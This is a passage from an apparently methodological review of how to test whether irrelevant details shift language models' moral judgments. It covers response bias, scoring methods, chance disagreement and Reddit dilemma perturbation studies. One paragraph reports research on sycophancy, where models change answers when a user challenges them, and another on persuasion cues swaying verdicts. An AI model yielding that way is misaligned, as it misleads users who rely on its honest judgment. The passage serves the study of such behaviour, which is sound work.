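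The rating prompt causes a separate problem because it implies that emotion should make a difference. It showed the model all three versions together, told it to consider how much acceptability "changes with emotions added", and asked for a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. The shifts therefore partly measure how a model responds when asked to find a difference. Asking for reasons may also matter. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that useless information diluted people's predictions more when they were accountable for them. Whether models react the same way is unknown, but a researcher can avoid the issue by showing each version in a separate conversation and leaving emotion out of the instructions.

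### What four human raters can show

Saim and Jiang also had four people rate all three versions of 100 of the Reddit situations. The average rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with a positive emotion and to 4.07 with a negative one. Only one person's ratings went up after positive emotions and down after negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts found in models, and they call the difference an alignment gap.

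Four people are too few to support that conclusion. Their individual shifts after a negative emotion ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. Treating the four as a random sample of raters gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to +1.0 for the average shift. For positive emotions, the interval is about −0.2 to +0.6. The shifts of Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash fall inside both intervals, so we can't tell these models apart from people using this data, though we can tell Qwen-3-8B apart because its shifts were far larger. The comparison would also be fairer if it used the models' ratings of the same 100 situations instead of their averages over all 4,678.

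Averaging over emotions also hides some agreement between people and models. All four people gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse, and Saim and Jiang acknowledge that this may reflect a real feature of moral psychology. All four also raised their ratings for compassion, the positive emotion with the largest effect on models. They disagreed about anger, which shifted their ratings by between −1.1 and +0.6. These results suggest that people find some emotions informative, which counts against treating those emotions as distractors.

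### Random text presented as a caption

Relevance is easier to judge when a question has a correct answer. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether an object was present. They then added a random Wikipedia sentence after the question. To keep it irrelevant, they removed words like "yes" and "no" and used an image-matching model to discard sentences that matched the picture. In another condition, they introduced the same sentence with the words "The following caption is possibly related to the image".

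These are the flip rates on MME, a benchmark of 2,374 questions about perception and reasoning:

| Model | Sentence added plainly | Sentence presented as a possible caption |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.8% | 7.9% |

For Qwen2-VL-7B, the plain sentence left accuracy almost unchanged (87.6% without it and 87.8% with it), but adding the caption label reduced accuracy to 60.1%. Most of the drop came from the model answering "no" more often. When the correct answer was "yes", the model originally gave it 90.6% of the time, but it did so only 21.1% of the time with the labelled sentence. Across all four models and four benchmarks, the label increased the flip rate in 12 of 16 comparisons, though often only slightly.

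The sentence was equally unrelated to the image in both conditions, but the label gave the model a reason to use it. A caption that doesn't mention a dog is weak evidence that the picture doesn't contain one. A study that introduces its distractor as "background" or "context" may make it relevant in the same way, and then record the result as distraction.

This account doesn't fit all the results, however. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer words to "true" and "false", the labelled sentence made LLaVA-1.5-7B give the positive answer more often instead. Its share of positive answers on POPE, a benchmark about which objects are present, rose from 44.1% to 86.6%. Weak evidence that an object is absent can't explain that increase. In a set of control runs on POPE, the label with no sentence after it changed 13.5% of LLaVA's answers, compared with 16.5% for the label and sentence together.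 The main results put the figure for both together at only 2.3%, so the control runs are best compared with one another. Putting the labelled sentence before the question instead of after it reduced the share of changed answers from 16.5% to 3.7%.

Wang and colleagues also describe how the change depends on the model's original confidence. They define a margin, m, as the logarithm of p(yes) / p(no), which is positive when the model favours "yes". The margin with the added text is then roughly a straight-line function of the margin without it:

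m(with text) ≈ a × m(without text) + b.

For LLaVA on POPE with the labelled sentence, a was 0.554 and b was −1.046. Suppose the model originally gives "yes" an 80% chance and "no" 20%, a margin of 1.39. The formula changes the margin to −0.28, or a 43% chance of "yes", so the answer flips. A model that started at 95% would still say "yes". The flip rate therefore depends on how many questions had small margins originally and on the strength of the distractor.

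### Tests to run before the experiment

The easiest test is to have people who don't know the hypothesis read each question with the added material and say whether the material gives any reason to answer differently, and in which direction. A few items should contain plainly relevant facts, to check that the raters are paying attention. The unrelated anecdotes and pictures that Shaw and colleagues used need this screening as much as emotion words do.

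Blind ratings can miss influences that people don't recognise. Schwarz describes a 1984 experiment in which most participants said an essay told them nothing useful about its author's opinion, then relied on it anyway. Raters may also disagree, as they probably would about remorse, so a study should report the share who saw a reason, not just that the item passed.

A human control group tests how people respond to the material. Each person should see only one version of a question, so nobody can work out what changed. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each person gives one rating, detecting a 0.25-point shift with 80% power requires roughly 570 people per version.

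Even a large human control group can't prove that an input is relevant, because irrelevant details affect people too. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 participants, whose judgments of both good and bad people became less extreme when the descriptions included uninformative details. If people and models shift in the same way, they may be making the same mistake. An average shift of zero among people is also ambiguous, because opposite reactions can cancel out.

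A test can also use a graded series of additions, from unrelated material to plainly relevant facts. For the hit-and-run, these might be a note about garbage collection in another city, a remark that the road is badly lit, and a report that a paramedic has arrived. The series shows how large a distractor's effect is compared with that of a real reason. Models evidently distinguished between helpful and irrelevant text in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, where they answered questions about images using retrieved passages. Helpful passages raised accuracy by 8.5 to 8.9 points, and irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

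The series can mislead if its steps also differ in length or vividness. It also doesn't show that the lowest step is completely irrelevant, so the order should come from blind ratings rather than the experimenter's intuition.

Finally, the prompt can say that the added paragraph was chosen at random and has nothing to do with the question. If the shift disappears, the model had probably been treating the paragraph as relevant. If the shift persists, that explanation becomes less likely, although the model may not have taken the statement into account. The statement could also draw attention to the paragraph or reveal that this is a test. Because Wang and colleagues' label changed answers by itself, the neutral control should include the same statement.

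If a prompt says that an input is unrelated to the question, that also has to be true. A prompt can't truthfully say this about the narrator's remorse for what the narrator did. To test the word "remorse" itself, a study could use it about someone else, for example in a separate sentence about a stranger who felt remorse over a missed dental appointment, and then ask about the puppy.

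## Measuring values rather than answering habits

Even if blind raters agree that the photograph of garbage gives no reason to abandon the hit-and-run victim, the photograph may still shift the model's score by creating a *response bias*. This is a tendency to say "yes", give high numbers or pick option A, whatever the question is. If "yes" means helping the victim, a photograph that makes "yes" more likely will seem to have made the model kinder.

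Models have answering habits even without a distractor. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. 404 Media's report on the study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? A model that answers "no" to both seems to put the call first in one version and the roommate first in the other. Labels can matter too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) almost entirely reversed one model's apparent moral preferences by renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

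### Forward and reverse questions

Psychologists deal with response bias by asking about the same trait in opposite directions. Agreeing with a *forward* item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a *reverse* item indicates less. If the trait is support for helping others, a forward item might be "A driver who finds an injured stranger should stop", and a reverse item might be "A driver who finds an injured stranger may drive on".

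Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write each answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise.

The midpoint is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keying is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The trait is the disposition the test is meant to measure, which here is the expressed value of helping. Bias is positive if the model leans towards high numbers and negative if it leans towards low ones. Noise covers whatever is peculiar to a single item, and it mostly averages out over many items. That leaves

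forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias.

A change in the trait moves the two means in opposite directions, while a change in bias moves them in the same direction. Solving the two equations gives

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint.

Here are some invented results for a model before and after a distractor:

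| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Distractor that changes only bias | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Distractor that changes only the trait | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the model rates every item higher. It agrees more strongly both that drivers should stop and that they may drive on. The trait estimate stays at 3.1, but the distractor would appear to raise the value of helping by 0.3 if the test had only forward items, and to lower it by 0.3 if the test had only reverse items.

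Adding a few reverse items reduces the problem without removing it. If r is the share of reverse items, and the researcher flips their scores in the usual way, the total score is

trait + (1 − 2r) × bias.

With three of the ten items reversed, the 0.3 rise in bias still adds 0.12 to the score. It adds nothing only when half the items are reversed.

The same logic applies to A-or-B questions, where the "keying" is the letter attached to the decent option. Asking each question in both orders (*counterbalancing*) makes a preference for A count once for helping and once against it. But these effects don't cancel exactly when probabilities are close to 1. Suppose a model helps with probability 0.97 in either order, and a distractor triples the odds of choosing A. The probability of helping rises to 0.99 when helping is A and falls to about 0.915 when it is B. The average drops from 0.97 to 0.95,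 although only the model's preference for a letter has changed. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids this, because the distractor adds the same amount in one order as it subtracts in the other. This matters for distractor studies because models take the decent action almost every time in many of the scenarios.

Reverse items also have to be real opposites. Someone can sensibly agree both that a driver should help and that a driver may leave once an ambulance arrives, but the formula would count this as bias.

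*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates how much a result can depend on interpreting the reversed question correctly. Braun gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options and then in yes-or-no forms, including "Do you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?", and concludes that the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. But for the "disagree" form, Braun compared how often each model said "no" with how often it had picked the negative option in the neutral version. The comparison should have been with the *positive* option, because a model that answers by content would say "no" to "Do you disagree…?" when it agrees.

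Applying the half-sum formula to Braun's published counts gives a different result. GPT-4o said "yes" to 42% of the "agree" questions and 57% of the "disagree" questions, an average of 49%, which is almost no lean. The other four models average between 60% and 65%, a lean towards "yes". Some of that lean could come from models misreading "disagree" as "agree", which the formula can't distinguish from bias.

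### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues applied their formula to 56 models. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already taken. The other 24 used questionnaires and choices between gambles to measure willingness to take risks, and came with data from 1,507 people. Each model answered every item in a new conversation at temperature 0.

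The main analysis uses the personality questionnaire, in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high mean scores on the forward items will have low mean scores on the reversed items, so the two means correlate negatively. If respondents differ mainly in bias, which moves both means in the same direction, the correlation is positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation.

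In people, the correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.82 to −0.69, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people. In models, they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81–90%. Excluding the five models that gave every item the same number lowered the correlations only to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies a share of roughly 78–87%. Models can mishandle the "not" that reverse items often contain, but leaving out the items with a "not" hardly changed the correlations.

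Stronger models were less biased, though the evidence for this depends on how one measures strength. Among open models, bias fell only slightly with size, and not significantly for any trait. Across the instruments with enough items of both kinds, proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues queried ten proprietary models in April and May 2026. This sample is too small to say much about any one company's models.

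Bias can also make a value questionnaire whose items all point the same way look very reliable, even when it mostly measures a preference for high numbers. Researchers often check a questionnaire's *internal consistency*, or how strongly the answers to its items correlate. On questionnaires with few or no reverse items, the models' answers were so consistent that a psychologist would normally take them as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced questionnaires, the consistency fell to about zero. The correlation between a questionnaire's share of reverse items and its consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

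All these figures describe differences between models. A distractor study compares one model with itself, so any constant bias cancels out. In the invented example, only the rise in bias from 0.7 to 1.0 distorts the result. Meyer and colleagues didn't test whether distractors cause such rises, so that remains an inference, but Wang and colleagues' captions pushed one model towards "no", which shows that irrelevant text can do something similar.

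The 81–90% is also a share of the total, so even a modest bias would produce a high figure if the models hardly differed in the trait. The study was not preregistered, and it covers personality and risk but no moral questions. Some of its items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a chatbot.

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) provide evidence that differences between models aren't all bias. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. They split the variation in ratings into what the models shared, each model's overall lean towards high or low numbers, each model's deviations on particular words, and noise. The word-specific deviations made up 16.9% of the variation on average, far more than chance would produce. However, the overall lean was unusually large for morality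 ratings. The 16.9% may also include some answering habits, because a model that uses both ends of the scale more than the others do would deviate from them word by word without leaning high or low overall.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, Lin (2027) asks how anyone can test whether a manipulation affects moral reasoning if they can't measure moral reasoning reliably. This is slightly too pessimistic for distractor studies, because random error averages out over enough questions and constant bias cancels when the two conditions are compared. An error that changes when the distractor appears does bias the comparison, so a study needs forward and reverse items in both conditions.

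### Probabilities, sampled choices and free text

How a researcher reads the answer can introduce further errors. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about topics such as family, religion and trust. The first method read the probability of the option's label, the second computed the probability of the whole answer ("A. Strongly agree"), and the third sampled ten written answers and counted the labels. The researchers then changed the prompt's style, reversed the labels and replaced the letters with other symbols.

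No method was robust to these changes, though larger models did better with all three. The probability of the whole answer was the most stable on average. Written answers weren't consistently more stable than label probabilities across prompt styles, but they were more stable under changes of order and label in two model families, Llama and Qwen. Whether the label was read with a leading space could matter more than the choice of method. Some models put most of their probability on "A" with the space, and reading the version without it could change their top answer on more than half the questions.

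*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger advantage for written answers. The models predicted how a described person would answer political surveys in the United States and Germany. For each method, the researchers measured how well a model's answers agreed across four presentations of the options: in full or as letters, each in the original or reversed order. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

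| Method | Models of 7–8 billion parameters | Models of 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities, only valid options allowed | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Written choice, only valid options allowed | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the same model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The two studies may have reached different results because they used different kinds of text answers. Shen and colleagues looked for an option label in the written answer, so the model still had to choose a letter. Ahnert and colleagues let the model write freely and matched its text to an option afterwards, which kept the labels out of the first answer. The tasks also differed, since one had the model predict how a described voter would answer and the other had it answer for itself.

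In a distractor study, these results put stability and sensitivity in conflict. Label probabilities register small shifts best, but they are also the most affected by the choice of labels and format. Averaging over both orders, as Shaw and colleagues did, removes only part of this effect. Sampling misses small probabilities. In Shen and colleagues' example, an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7. Free-text answers avoid the labels but may hide a small shift.

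Stability alone is also a poor reason to choose a measure. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly robust but uninformative. To check whether each method responded to relevant information, they named a country in the prompt and looked at whether the answers moved towards that country's survey results. Label probabilities moved the most for most models, while free-text answers hardly moved for several, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A distractor study could run the same check with a paramedic's report from the scene. If a model's free-text answers don't change after that report, it means very little that they don't change after the garbage either.

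Shen and colleagues also tested whether the measured values matched the models' ratings of concrete actions. One scenario for the question of how important family is had a spouse suggest that elderly parents move in. The model rated two actions, agreeing to this and proposing a nearby care home. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and some smaller models showed none. For two Qwen models, the correlations were higher with text, at around 0.4.

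A reasonable compromise is to use probabilities as the main measure and collect written answers to a random subset of the questions. If the probability of helping falls but the written answers never become less helpful, the study has found a shift in how the model picks an answer letter, but little evidence that its values changed.

### Whether crude scoring explains the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in language models comes from how their answers are scored. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual crude methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the options or searching the text for a fixed pattern, and then with another model, which was given the correct answer and judged whether the response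 meant the same thing.

The scoring method made a very large difference for some models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under crude scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became far more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge. Careful rules worked about as well as a judge on mathematics problems, where the scoring software could recognise equivalent formulas.

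The warning about crude scoring also applies to value questions. If a distractor makes a model write "I would stop and help" where it used to write "A", a program that looks for a letter will record a change, although the model's choice is the same. But the stability that Hua and colleagues found generalizes much less well to value questions.

One reason is that the judge had an answer key, whereas on a value question it has to decide what position the text takes, and a reply like "I'd slow down and see whether anyone else had stopped" might count as either option. Another reason is that average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. The human annotators checked 300 questions and found that all 12 templates led to the same right-or-wrong verdict on 73% of them. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the verdict, even though the average score barely moved.

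In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) made the same prompt changes to three sets of questions with right answers and three about politics and values, then measured how often a model gave its own most common answer. The average was 84.9% for questions with right answers and 78.7% for questions about politics and values. The gap was very small when they replaced words with synonyms (93.8% and 93.3%) and much larger when they changed the layout (87.3% and 74.3%).

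The largest gap came from shuffling the options, where consistency was 48.5% and 32.8%. These two figures need some caution because Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer through the shuffle "when one exists", and a value question has none. If they compared letters rather than the options behind them, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent. Without the shuffled prompts, the averages are 91% and 86%, so value questions are still about 5 points less stable. All of these tests used forced choices at temperature 0, so they don't show whether the gap would disappear with free-text answers.

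### Comparing the prompt's effect with a real difference

A flip rate or a distance between answers is hard to interpret without a comparison. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, provide one by varying both the form of the prompt and the thing they want to measure in the same experiment. They gave 13 small open models descriptions of five different people and had each model answer two personality questionnaires as each person. The person should affect the answers. They also used five versions each of the description's wording, the instructions, the item's wording and the option symbols, none of which should affect the answers. This makes 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts per item.

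On the Big Five questionnaire, two prompts that should have been equivalent produced answers for the same person that differed by about half a point to one point on the five-point scale. Changing the instructions or option symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the description or the item.

Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each component explained, and defined the *artifact share* as

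variation explained by the four irrelevant components / (variation explained by those four + variation explained by the person).

It was above 50% for a substantial share of items, even in models with 14 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but none did well on every item.

Like most value questions, these items have no right answer, so this study is closer to a distractor study than Hua and colleagues' benchmarks are. But it measured personality rather than morality, it tested assigned personas rather than the models' default behaviour, and its largest model was small by current standards. The study also used only option probabilities, one of the methods Hua and colleagues blame for exaggerating sensitivity. Schwager and colleagues reply that two Qwen models put almost all their probability on valid options and were still unstable. That rules out one kind of scoring error,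 but free-text answers might still have been steadier.

A distractor study that already compares the photograph with a plainly relevant fact, such as the paramedic's arrival, could also vary the instructions, the option symbols and the order of the options. If the photograph shifts the answers about as much as switching from letters to numerals does, it is another formatting effect. The result is much more interesting if the photograph shifts the answers half as much as the paramedic's arrival does and also shifts the trait estimate.

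The artifact share needs careful interpretation because it depends on the inputs the researcher chooses. It compares the sum of four irrelevant components with a single relevant one, which would look weak if the five people described had similar personalities. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions, which mention things like yoga and street photography, may say too little about personality to produce large differences. In the hit-and-run version, a relevant detail as weak as a paramedic who "may be on the way" would make the effect of almost any photograph look large by comparison.

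## Finding out how often answers change by chance

If a model helps the hit-and-run victim with probability 0.9, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time. If a researcher adds the photograph of garbage to the second run and it has no effect, the runs will still disagree 18% of the time. Researchers therefore can't interpret a flip rate without knowing the model's chance disagreement, the rate at which its answers differ between runs of an unchanged prompt.

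Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, nearly mistook one for the other. They were testing whether a model acting as a clinician makes different decisions when only the patient's demographic description changes. In a pilot with four cases and six decisions per case, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions. That looks alarming, but repeating the original description changed 5 of the 24. (Even the 5 isn't a pure measure of chance, because some of the original prompts had accidentally been worded differently.)

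### What chance alone predicts

Let p be the probability that the model helps without the photograph, and q the probability that it helps with it. Two runs without the photograph disagree if one helps and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest, at 50%, when the model is evenly torn. For one run without the photograph and one with it, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

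expected flip rate = average chance disagreement of the two conditions + (q − p)².

Suppose the photograph lowers the probability of helping from 0.9 to 0.8. Two runs without the photograph would disagree 18% of the time by chance, and two runs with it would disagree 32% of the time, an average of 25%. The expected flip rate between a run without the photograph and a run with it is 26%, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the flip rate.

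The average has to cover both conditions. If the photograph instead raised the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the flip rate would again be 26%, below the 32% chance disagreement at baseline. A researcher who measured chance disagreement only at baseline would find fewer flips than expected and might conclude that the photograph did nothing. A flip rate at the chance level is therefore weak evidence of no effect, and small effects are easier to find by measuring the net shift.

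Chance disagreement also varies too much across decisions and models for researchers to rely on a rate from another study. In their main experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran sixteen cases ten times each on a model labelled Claude Haiku 4.5. Its decisions disagreed in 8.7% of pairs of runs overall, but the rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates.

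The check is still needed at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server traffic. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding gives slightly different sums. In one test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, so the problem is probably smaller for a one-letter answer than for an answer that follows a page of reasoning.

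### Altered versions of everyday dilemmas

In *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) compared flips with chance disagreement. They had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judge 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could place the fault with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that the post gave too little information.

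A language model then wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Three had surface edits, which added, removed or changed a detail that was supposed to be morally irrelevant. Six had persuasion cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two changed the narrator's perspective, for example by calling the narrator "the main person". The four models made 129,156 judgments of these versions.

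The last column of the table is a correction, explained below. The other figures are from the paper.

| Model | Flips: surface edits | Flips: persuasion cues | Flips: changed perspective | Paper's chance figure | Flips expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
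| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

Of the surface edits, adding one irrelevant sentence, such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season", is the most like a distractor. It flipped 8.1% of verdicts, compared with 7.9% for removing a sentence and 6.9% for changing a trivial detail.

### Whether the surface flips are chance

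Each model's flip rate should be compared with that model's own chance figure. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of the surface edits, almost twice its chance figure of 3.9%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead compare the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits with the range of chance figures across models, from 4% for the steadiest to 13% for the least steady, and conclude that the edits stay largely within chance.

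The 3.9% chance figure also measures something different from a flip rate. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all its repeated runs on 96.1% of the dilemmas, so 3.9% is the share on which at least one run differed. A flip rate compares only one new verdict with the original on each dilemma. A disagreement is more likely to appear across several runs, so 3.9% overstates how often a single new run would flip.

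We can correct for this by assuming three runs per dilemma and two possible verdicts, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The three runs do not all agree with probability 3p(1 − p), while two single runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The rate of chance flips between two single runs is therefore two thirds of the paper's figure, or 2.6% for GPT-4.1.

If the original verdict is instead the majority of the three runs, a new run contradicts it with probability

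p(1 − p) × [1 + 4p(1 − p)].

The expected rate of chance flips is one third of the non-unanimous share when the model strongly favours one verdict, and two thirds when it is equally likely to give either. For GPT-4.1, between 1.3% and 2.6% of verdicts should flip by chance, but 7.3% actually flipped. If the paper's non-unanimous share came from more than three runs, the expected rate would be even lower.

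With this correction, surface flips exceed chance for GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen, and only DeepSeek's 8.2% is within the range expected by chance. The excess is roughly 5 to 6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 1 to 4 for Qwen. These figures are approximate because the real task had five possible verdicts, but three-way splits should be rare enough to make little difference.

The excess doesn't prove that irrelevant details changed the verdicts, because some edits made unintended changes and others may have altered relevant details. Two people checked 100 altered texts of all kinds, and one found unintended changes in 19% of them and the other in 8%. One edit deliberately removed a sentence giving the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image. Inserting a fixed sentence with a program, instead of having a model rewrite the post, avoids unintended changes. Blind ratings of relevance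 help identify details that could reasonably affect the verdict.

### Unstable answers without a shift

Even if the surface edits did add some flips, those flips might have had no overall direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the changes as largely symmetric. Their appendix counts flips between blaming the narrator (alone or with others) and clearing the narrator. Subtracting the flips caused by other kinds of edit from the totals leaves 2,170 surface flips. Of these, 239 moved towards blame, 490 moved towards clearing the narrator, and the rest, about two thirds, did neither.

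Flips in one direction outnumber those in the other two to one, but the net movement is 251 out of roughly 35,000 judgments, or 0.7 percentage points. Even that could be an artifact of comparing single runs with a majority. If a model blames the narrator with probability 0.9 in each of a set of dilemmas, the majority of three runs will almost always be "blame". A new run will then flip from "blame" to "clear" about 10% of the time and from "clear" to "blame" only 2.5% of the time, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing single runs with single runs gives 9% in each direction.

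The persuasion cues flipped only slightly more verdicts than the surface edits did, but their flips had a clear direction. Cues meant to make the narrator look guilty flipped 11.4% of verdicts, about 4 points more than the surface edits, with 1,931 flips towards blame and 601 away from it. Cues meant to help the narrator, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", also moved more verdicts towards blame (1,404) than away from it (938). Although these cues aren't task-irrelevant, since a friend's opinion or an admission of repeated bad behaviour can be evidence, they show that edits with similar flip rates can have very different effects.

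### Narrator perspective and question format

The 24.3% flip rate for changed perspective is far above any plausible chance rate, but perspective probably isn't the only cause. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote the posts, they also changed the question and the answer labels. The original prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and offered the forum's abbreviations, while the new prompts asked about fault and offered labels such as "At_Fault".

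Posts on the forum are normally in the first person, so the first-person version mainly removed references to Reddit, turning "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version flipped 27.3%, so the switch to third person may account for only about 6 percentage points.

*ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts the model as an android making moral decisions, provides a cleaner test. Its third-person version kept the scenario content, dialogue, images and answer labels the same, and some models' rates of choosing to shoot still changed significantly. But switching to the third person also changes whether the model is choosing for itself or for another character, which is a bigger change than calling a Reddit poster "the main person".

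Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes to only the question format, using 100 unaltered dilemmas. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set up a model, changed 22.5%. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, although GPT-4.1's verdicts varied less than Claude's when the prompt stayed the same.

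Removing the answer options and letting the models give ordinary advice changed 55% of verdicts. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this change is probably scoring error, because another model had to translate the advice into a verdict. On 59 test answers, that model agreed with one human rater only 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, while the two raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame.

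A low rate of chance disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a new format. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports an even larger effect of format. With "yes" printed first and extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". A distractor study has to keep the format identical across conditions, or vary it the same way in each, because an accidental difference in format could easily have a larger effect than the distractor.

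### Ambiguous cases flip most

Verdicts flipped most often in dilemmas without a clear culprit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report flip rates of 54.0% when the original verdict was that no one was at fault, 50.6% when everyone was, 29.8% when only the narrator was, and 8.9% when only the other party was. The ranking is more reliable than the exact rates, which are inconsistent with the paper's overall flip rate of 12.4%. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, the rates for each verdict imply an overall rate of at least 18%.

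The paper also measured ambiguity directly by asking the same question fifteen times. It used runs 2 to 15 to measure how widely a model's verdicts varied, and run 1 as the original verdict when counting flips. Without this separation, a single odd run could make a dilemma look ambiguous and also create a flip. The more a model's verdicts varied, the more often they flipped after an edit, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

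In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found the same pattern when a user challenges a model's answer. Across eleven models and about 760,000 trials, they compared conversations that included a challenge with otherwise identical ones that didn't. The effect was several times larger when the model was already close to changing its answer. But in the most affected cases, questions on which a model was certain still contributed about half of the total effect, so a study shouldn't drop them.

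As with Wang and colleagues' captions, the flip rate depends on how many questions are borderline, so results from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

### Estimating chance disagreement

A researcher should run every condition the same number of times, say ten runs per scenario with nothing added, ten with a neutral picture and ten with the garbage photograph. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the runs and recording the time of each. If all the baseline runs come first and the provider updates the model overnight, the update will look like an effect of the photograph.

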